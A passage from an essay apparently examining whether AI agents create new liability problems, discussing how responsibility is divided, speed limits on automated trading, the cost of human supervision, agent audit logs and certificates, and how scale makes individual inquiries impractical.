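The law would need to change as well. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* explains that traditional liability rules place the whole liability on one or a few parties, which does not suit a market or a chain of agents. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, without reducing what the firm using the system owes. All of this is possible where someone controls entry to a market. Nobody controls entry to the open internet, but the same is true of the atmosphere, and people have struggled for decades to divide responsibility for emissions without finding a good remedy. The worst version of this difficulty is therefore older than AI agents.

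### Speed beyond human reaction

Speed is the weakest reason to think AI makes the problem new. The programs in the Flash Crash mostly followed fixed rules, and they were already too fast for people to keep up with. Matthias gives two older examples, a nuclear power plant and a group of 16 lifts, which no person could control in real time. Engineers protect such systems with automatic limits, and the five-second pause in E-mini trading worked the same way.

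Svetlova warns that such limits can backfire if they make most firms withdraw at once. That is a good reason to set the limit at the exchange instead of at each firm, but the same reason applied equally to the simpler programs of 2010.

Human supervision is harder to preserve because it can remove the reason for using the machine. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would make the program safe, but a clinic with a pathologist would not need it. In such cases supervision works but takes as much work as the machine saves. People will often be unwilling to do it, so a duty to supervise may have little effect in practice.

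### Opacity between systems

Companies in a supply chain have long hidden things from one another, and regulators have responded with audits and compulsory records. *AUDITA* (2026) adapts these methods to AI agents. It proposes that agents carry certificates showing who delegated what to them and that their actions be recorded, so that the causes of a particular bad outcome can be traced. Most AI audits instead check how a company documents and monitors its systems in general.

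This remedy could work better for software than for people, because a program can log every message, while officials settle many things in unrecorded conversations. Privacy limits its use, however. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that the people behind agents have legitimate reasons not to identify themselves to every platform and counterpart. Courts already handle similar conflicts when they order a bank to name the owner of an account.

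*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, claims that something more fundamental has changed. It says that when several systems decide a patient's care among themselves, their "compound opacity" challenges the basis of medical liability, because even the developers may not understand the intermediate steps. Yet a patient's treatment already emerges from exchanges between doctors, nurses and laboratories, and courts decide malpractice cases by asking whether each person met a standard of care, without reconstructing every thought. A court could ask the same of whoever chose, tested and connected the systems. Logs would not explain why a model answered as it did, and even good logs often fail to identify the decisive step. This makes the inquiry more expensive and less certain, but the court would still have those people's conduct to judge.

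### How much the surviving differences matter

Two differences partly remain. An AI agent can make a choice that, in an organisation, a person would have made and could be blamed for, and it can enter dealings that no person agreed to. Both remove a human judgement that the old remedies implicitly relied on. People still have some control, though, because somebody decides to release the agent and what to let it do. If that decision was careless, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that the blame lies there. If it was careful, there may be nobody to blame, as in some accidents without AI. The two differences make such cases more common, especially in criminal law, which depends most on intent.

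The increase in scale may matter most. An inquiry that works for one disaster may be impractical for a thousand small ones. The SEC's staff spent 19 months on New York City's finances. At that pace, a single team would need about 1,600 years to examine a thousand cases, and no court would fund such an inquiry into a textbook that was overpriced for a week. Since agents are cheap to create, many of the harms may be small and numerous. It would still be possible to judge individual responsibility in each case, but hardly anyone would pay for it.

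The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias, nearly twenty years after his article, thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is an old problem of power. Tackling large companies could also reduce costs, because making one supplier test copies of its model together could prevent harms that would otherwise need thousands of separate inquiries.
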